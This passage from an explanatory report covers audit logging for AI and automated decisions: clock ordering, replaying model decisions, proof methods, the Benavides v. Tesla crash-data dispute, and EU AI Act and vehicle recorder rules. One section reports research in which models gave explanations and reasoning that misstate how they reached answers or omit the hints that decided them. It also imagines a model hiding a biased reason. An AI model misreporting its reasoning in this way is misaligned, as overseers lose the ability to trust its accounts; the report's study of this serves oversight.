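The third possible verdict is "unknown". An auditor who finds no record can call the log incomplete only after searching everywhere the auditor's copy of it could be. Retries can also lead to this verdict, because the auditor may have every record of an agent's first attempt at a refund and still not know whether the agent tried again. The verdict is then "complete" for the first attempt but "unknown" for the refund as a whole.

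A log can pass this check with an important record missing if the list of required records omits it, so the operator shouldn't write that list alone. Wu and colleagues worked through invented cases and haven't tested the method on a running system. The hardest part there will probably be identifying every action that should have left a record.

### Putting the events in order

Records from two machines carry times from two clocks, which may disagree. For example, a bank locks a customer's account after a theft, and 5 milliseconds later another server wrongly approves a payment from it. The second server's clock is 10 milliseconds slow, so the records show the approval before the lock.

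| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Bank locks the account | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.000 |
| Server approves the payment | 10:00:00.005 | 09:59:59.995 |

The log puts the approval before the lock, so the payment looks proper and the bank may refuse to compensate the customer. Hashes and signatures can't reveal the error, because the server really did write that time. Investigators can rely on the order of two timestamps only under this condition:

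difference between the timestamps > largest error of clock 1 + largest error of clock 2

If both clocks had stayed within 1 millisecond of the true time, the log would have shown the approval between 3 and 7 milliseconds after the lock. Even a 3-millisecond gap is more than the combined error of 2 milliseconds, so the order would have been certain.

EU law has set limits on clock errors in share trading since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) explained that authorities must be able to reconstruct the events of an order in sequence, across several exchanges. It gave trading firms these limits:

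| Activity | Largest error | Timestamps at least as fine as |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading by algorithm | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Most other trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice, or where a person must respond | 1 second | 1 second |

Two high-frequency firms' clocks could thus differ by 200 microseconds and both comply. The regulation mentions exchanges that receive several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 a second, orders arrive 200 microseconds apart on average, so even clocks that meet the strictest limit couldn't always show which of two firms acted first. An exchange can still use its own clock to sequence the messages it receives.

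Firms also had to show the exact point at which their systems applied the timestamp. This is especially important for an after-the-fact log, because a system that stamps each record when writing it, half a second after the decision, gives the wrong time for the decision even if its clock is perfect. Regulation 2025/1155, which also covers clock synchronisation, replaced these rules on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*.

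A designer can often avoid relying on clocks. If the payment server records the number of the last lock notice it received, the log shows whether the notice had arrived when the server approved the payment. That usually matters more for assigning blame than which event came first by a few milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues number each of an agent's actions and can tag those that ran at the same time, so an auditor won't assume that one action caused another just because it was recorded first.

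### What to save for a re-run

If the log already holds the model's answer, a re-run can test whether the recorded model really produces it. It can also show what would have changed the answer, for example whether the bank would have blocked the transfer if the receiving account had been a year old. For either purpose, the system must have saved the following when it made the decision:

| What to save | What it includes | What goes wrong without it |
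|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything the model received, including standing instructions and retrieved documents | The re-run answers a different question |
| Model version | A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | An updated model may decide differently |
| Settings | The blocking threshold, or how much randomness a language model may use | The same model may follow different rules |
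| Random seed | The number that determines the model's random choices | A language model may choose different words |
| Tool results | The balance and account history as the model saw them | A new query returns today's data |
| Software and hardware | The program that runs the model and the type of processor | Rounding may differ |

The re-run must use the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again, or an investigator who re-runs a refund might pay it twice. A bank that rents a model from another company usually can't save the weights, so its contract should require the provider to keep the old version available for as long as customers can sue.

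### Why the same model can give different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time and normally picks each token partly at random. An operator can make it always take the most likely token, or save the random seed to reproduce the same picks. But *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can still lead to different outputs.

The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only four digits would add 0.4 to 1,000 and get 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then a total of 1,001. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and a language model adds up an enormous number of values for each token.

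The order of these additions can depend on other customers' requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in September 2025 as the main reason answers vary. The effect is usually too small to notice, but if "block" and "allow" are almost equally likely, a different batch size can change the decision. To repeat the original sums exactly, an investigator would need to know the size of every batch, which an ordinary decision record doesn't include.

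Besides the batch, results can vary because the server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse intermediate results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that an operator has to make the whole server repeatable, because repeatable arithmetic achieves little if its inputs vary.

### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that they give the same result for any batch size. A model with 8 billion parameters produced identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server did about 61.5% less work in the same time. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. A server that had made 1,000 decisions a second would make about 385 with the first version and 660 with the second.

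This slowdown affects every request in a batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that adding a single request that had to be repeatable cut the whole batch's output by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. To avoid this, the LLM-42 system generates text at full speed, then checks the requests that must be repeatable and redoes any part that fails. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of such requests, so a bank could use this method for its fraud decisions and not for its customer-service chats.

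*CoRun*, published in August, keeps most of the standard fast calculations. Most of these give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so CoRun pads batches to keep their shape the same. In the paper's tests, the repeatable version of matrix multiplication, a basic operation, had an overhead of up to 36 times, which is why avoiding it saves so much.

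If the model's answers aren't repeatable, an investigator can still run it many times. If it blocks the transfer in 990 of 1,000 runs, the original block was probably not due to chance, but if it blocks the transfer in only 520, chance may have decided the outcome. Only the record made at the time shows which answer the customer got.

### Checking an answer without repeating it exactly

An investigator who suspects that a provider secretly used a cheaper model can check the recorded answer for evidence. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues have a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to have used read the answer and predict each token from the ones before it, using the original random seed. Rounding causes a few mismatches even if the claim is true, but a different model causes many more. The method could reliably detect a version with heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens,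 with no extra work for the provider. It would be much less useful for a fraud-detection model that answers only "block" or "allow".

A cryptographic proof of computation gives much stronger evidence. It shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, and an outsider can check it without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. If each proof took 15 minutes, a bank making 58 decisions a second would have about 52,000 proofs in progress at once. Newer methods may be faster, but for large models the sensible approach is to save the inputs and a hash of the model when the decision is made, and to produce a proof only if somebody disputes it.

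These proofs work with whole numbers, so the bank would have to convert its model first. The proof would then cover the converted model, which may not always agree with the original. When Abolfadl converted the money-laundering detector to another format, 774 decisions changed. Even a proof for the right model can't show that the input was true, or that the bank acted on the output.

### Asking the model for its reasons

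A week after blocking the transfer, the model has no memory of the decision. Asking it for a reason would be much easier than reconstructing the decision, but it would read whatever the investigator gave it and write a plausible reason, just as it would for another model's decision.

Lindsey and colleagues tested such an explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's answer was correct, but when asked how it had reached it, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

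The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A bank's model could likewise block a transfer because of the customer's foreign name and cite only the age of the receiving account.

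Newer models may give more accurate explanations of their decisions, but an investigator can't tell whether an explanation is accurate from the explanation alone. It can still suggest what to test. If it mentions the account's age, the investigator can re-run the decision with a different age and see whether the result changes.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash shows how hard it can be to obtain a record, even one that the system made and sent within moments. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he looked down for a dropped phone. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

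The car's Autopilot computer sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its cameras had seen and what the software had done. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed the snapshot had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. The record would now survive even if the car were destroyed, but only Tesla could find it.

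About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data from one of them and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

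Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla normally indexed snapshots by the number of the car's computer and the number of the trip. It searched for both, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In Wu and colleagues' terms, Tesla should have answered "unknown", because a record can exist even if a search of two indexes doesn't find it.

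The plaintiffs got the computers back from the police in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that the computer might update its software and destroy evidence by overwriting the deleted files. He worked from a copy of its memory instead. In October, five and a half years after the crash, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it. That confirmation was an independent trace of a record that Tesla had missed in its own search.

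It is less clear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. According to the court order, Tesla had the data all along. At the trial, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its copy, and Law360 reported that a Tesla engineer couldn't explain how the data had been deleted. Tesla (2025) later argued that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent in not finding the data sooner, but saw too little evidence that it had hidden them on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

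The recovered data established what the car had detected, but each side used them to support its own case. A video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and that he had kept the car from braking by pressing the accelerator.

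In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because the plaintiffs had spent so much of the first trial accusing it of a cover-up. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury awarded the punitive damages because of the missing data. If she was right, failing to find the record cost Tesla far more than the crash did, but nobody can be sure how the jurors reached the figure.

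Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

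## What laws and standards require of the record

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it sets no deadline for saving a record and doesn't require records to be tamper-evident. Two standards are meant to supply the details, but their drafts leave both choices largely to the company that builds the system. Vehicle rules give exact figures, though mostly for how much data a recorder must keep and in what detail. Neither the Act nor the vehicle rules require a record to be safely stored before the system acts.

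### Article 12 of the AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also let the provider, which sells the system under its own name, monitor it after the sale, and let the deployer, which uses it, monitor how it runs.

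A lender that saves each credit decision half a second after sending it could meet these requirements as easily as one that saves it before sending. The requirements could be read more strictly, because a log that regularly loses the record of whatever caused a crash is a poor tool for identifying risks. A regulator might make that argument after a serious loss, but a designer can't use it to work out how many milliseconds of delay are acceptable.

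The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs and wouldn't stop a provider from rewriting its own.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance. Suppose cameras in a railway station compare 20,000 faces with a watchlist between 08:00 and 18:00 and flag one. The log must contain the start and end times, the watchlist used, the image that matched and the identity of the people who checked the result. It needn't contain the match score, the software version or the other 19,999 images. Leaving those images out protects the privacy of the people in them, but it also prevents anyone from later finding out why the system missed a wanted person.

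The lack of a deadline does little harm in this case. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which gives the system plenty of time to save the record. EU or national law can waive the double check for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

### Many fast systems fall outside the logging duty

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a modern version of the Vincennes' Aegis system. It does cover a product sold for both military and civilian use.

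Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into the same group. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI, including logging requirements, to the machinery rules. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

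The bank's fraud model is probably outside the duty too. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The customer with the blocked transfer would have to rely on banking and data protection law. Software that cuts off infected servers is probably outside as well, because the Act's introductory text says components used only for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components.

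Article 12 still covers some systems that must act within seconds, including medical devices, software that ranks emergency calls, and safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. For most of the other fast systems discussed so far, the relevant requirements are in other laws.

### The new dates

The logging duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. The 2026 regulation postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the main reason was that the standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

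Older systems may never have to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. In 2029, a lender could therefore buy a credit-scoring system that lacks an adequate log, because the first customer bought the same version in November 2027. Providers that update their models often will probably lose this exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

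### How long to keep the logs

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Providers that are financial institutions keep their logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. If another law also sets a retention period, the longer one applies, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

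Six months is a short time to keep records that a lawsuit may need. The families in the Key Largo crash began asking Tesla for its data four years after the collision. If a six-month minimum had been the only rule, Tesla could have deleted the data three and a half years before they asked.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep logs only for the minimum period. At 114 gigabytes a day, six months of the bank's full payment records would take up about 21 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. Data protection law is a stronger reason, since it can require an operator to delete personal data it no longer needs. The operator should therefore write down which uses of the log justify keeping it longer.

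### Two unfinished standards

A company doesn't have to follow a standard to comply with the Act, but authorities presume that it complies if it follows one whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. After CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, publish an AI standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it passes, has the reference published.

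Two standards cover logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970, which applies to any AI system, and the European prEN 18229-1, which builds on it and links it to the Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that neither was final. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just entered a 12-week ballot. The ballot opened on 28 May, according to the Serbian standards catalogue entry *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026). *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the finished international text as a 2026 edition, but a catalogue of European drafts gives May and June 2027 as the publication dates for the European versions.

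The first AI standard referenced in the Official Journal, in October 2026, covered quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company designing its log in late 2026 therefore had no logging standard that would give it a presumption of compliance.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on AI standards if the first ballot goes well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that ballot would then have to wait for the next version. A weakness that reviewers found in the rules on protecting logs could therefore remain in the first edition.

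CEN-CENELEC's November 2025 draft standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, sets no general deadline for saving a record. Its introduction says that some uses need logs in real time or nearly so, while others allow a delay. It also warns that logging can slow a system down, but sets no limit on the slowdown.

The standard recommends that log entries have a timestamp ("should"), but it requires the timestamp to record the time of the event ("shall"), as precisely as that type of event needs. A program that stamps each record when it writes it, half a second after the event, would therefore violate that requirement if half a second matters for that event.

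The organisation must identify its own integrity requirements and protect the information accordingly. The draft mentions checking the log for tampering only as something logging "can" include. A small company could reasonably conclude that a password on the log server is enough, while a bank could conclude that it needs outside checkpoints.

The list of what the provider must document may be the most useful part for an auditor. The provider must justify which events it logs, how accurate its timestamps are and its limits on memory, storage and processing power. Where applicable, it must also specify what the system does when logging fails, for example because the log memory is full. A provider whose monitoring program silently overwrites its oldest records, as Microsoft's did in 2024, would have to state that in advance. The customer could then object or set up an alarm.

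The draft also suggests logging more often during a cyberattack, which would give investigators more detail but make an overflow more likely.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that logs required by law need persistent storage, secure backups, and rules on who may read, write or delete them.

The European draft standard *prEN 18229-1* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) requires logs to let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requirement tests the product, so a log could meet it and still not show why a lender refused a particular applicant.

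The provider must base the level of traceability on the harm the system could do. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is sensible because some harm takes years to appear. But keeping logs longer doesn't help if a crash destroys a record before it is saved.

The draft's definition of an event is unusually good because it includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a log could record that an alarm failed to sound or that nobody reviewed a payment before its deadline. The draft also defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, neither of which a hash chain alone can establish. But its rules on implementing, storing and protecting logs together take up less than a page, so detailed requirements for checkpoints or outside copies seem unlikely.

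### What vehicle recorders must keep

Most new cars have an event data recorder. It continuously holds the last few seconds of measurements, such as speed, accelerator position and braking, in temporary memory. If the car's speed changes abruptly or an airbag goes off, the recorder saves those measurements permanently. The saved record is therefore an after-the-fact log of data captured at the time.

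The US rule for these recorders, Part 563 of the federal transport regulations, originally required 5 seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule raising this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, which increases the readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200. At 62 miles an hour, the speed of the Key Largo crash, the recorder would cover the last 554 metres before impact instead of the last 139.

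The rule also requires that the data remain readable for at least ten days after a crash test, and that the recorder lock the data after an airbag deployment so that later events can't overwrite them. But it doesn't require cryptographic protection or even require a car to have a recorder. A collision with a pedestrian may change the car's speed too little to trigger a recording. The required measurements don't include what an automated driving system's cameras detected, which is why the "snapshot" was so important in the case against Tesla.

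UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It requires a separate recorder, mainly to establish whether the car or the driver was in control. The recorder makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason, the date and the time to the second. If several entries have the same time, the recorder must show their order.

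A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres in a second, so these entries can show that the car issued a takeover request before it crashed, but not always whether the driver had time to react. The data must be retrievable after a severe impact and without the car's main power supply. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation explicitly requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasure, though it leaves the method to the manufacturer.

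### Should AI rules set figures too?

Exact figures make a rule much easier to enforce. An inspector can crash a car, read out the recorder and count the measurements. If the rule only requires "appropriate" logging, the inspector has to dispute the provider's justification, and the provider may have chosen the weaker option because it was cheaper. Exact figures also let an investigator compare records from different companies, as the EU's limits on clock errors do in share trading. They also help an engineer defend synchronous writes to colleagues who want a faster system.

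The main objection to a single time limit is that AI systems differ too much. A limit of one second would be easy to meet for software that ranks job applicants, but almost useless against an intruder who needs 5 milliseconds to reach the log. A limit of 5 milliseconds would rule out many consumer drives and any copy in a distant city. Requiring every record to be stored safely before the system acts could also dangerously delay an emergency brake.

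Numerical requirements also take a long time to set and change. In December 2015, Congress told the US agency to study how many seconds a vehicle recorder should cover, and the agency adopted the 20-second rule nine years later. AI systems change much more in two years than cars did in those nine. A badly chosen number can give false assurance, as a storage deadline in share trading would if there were no five-second limit for alerts.

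The objection is convincing against a single figure for all AI, but it doesn't justify having none. Sector regulators can set figures that suit their systems, and the Commission could start with the machinery rules it has to write by 2028. For everything else, a rule could require each provider to measure its longest exposure window at peak load, once for crashes and once for tampering, and give the results to customers and regulators. An inspector could check the crash figure by cutting the power. The ISO/IEC draft already requires providers to justify their timestamps and specify how they handle failures, so the rule would add little work.

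A rule can also specify the order of events without specifying a time. The draft internet standard that Shaw cites does this by requiring a record before every high-risk action. An inspector can test that as easily on a slow system as on a fast one, and the rule won't become outdated when storage drives improve.

| Rule | Timing | Integrity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic recording, no deadline | No requirement for tamper-evident logs | At least six months |
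| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Start and end of each use, no deadline for saving | No requirement for tamper-evident logs | At least six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Depends on the use; timestamps must show when the event happened | The organisation identifies its own requirements | As long as the law requires, with backups |
| prEN 18229-1 (2026 draft) | Automatic recording throughout the life cycle | Short clause on log protection | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify and attribute it |
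| US Part 563, as amended in 2024 | Last 20 seconds before a crash, ten readings a second, saved after the trigger | Locked against overwriting once an airbag deploys | Readable for at least ten days after a crash test |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | An entry for each listed event, timed to the second | Adequate protection against manipulation | Set by national law; oldest entries overwritten first |
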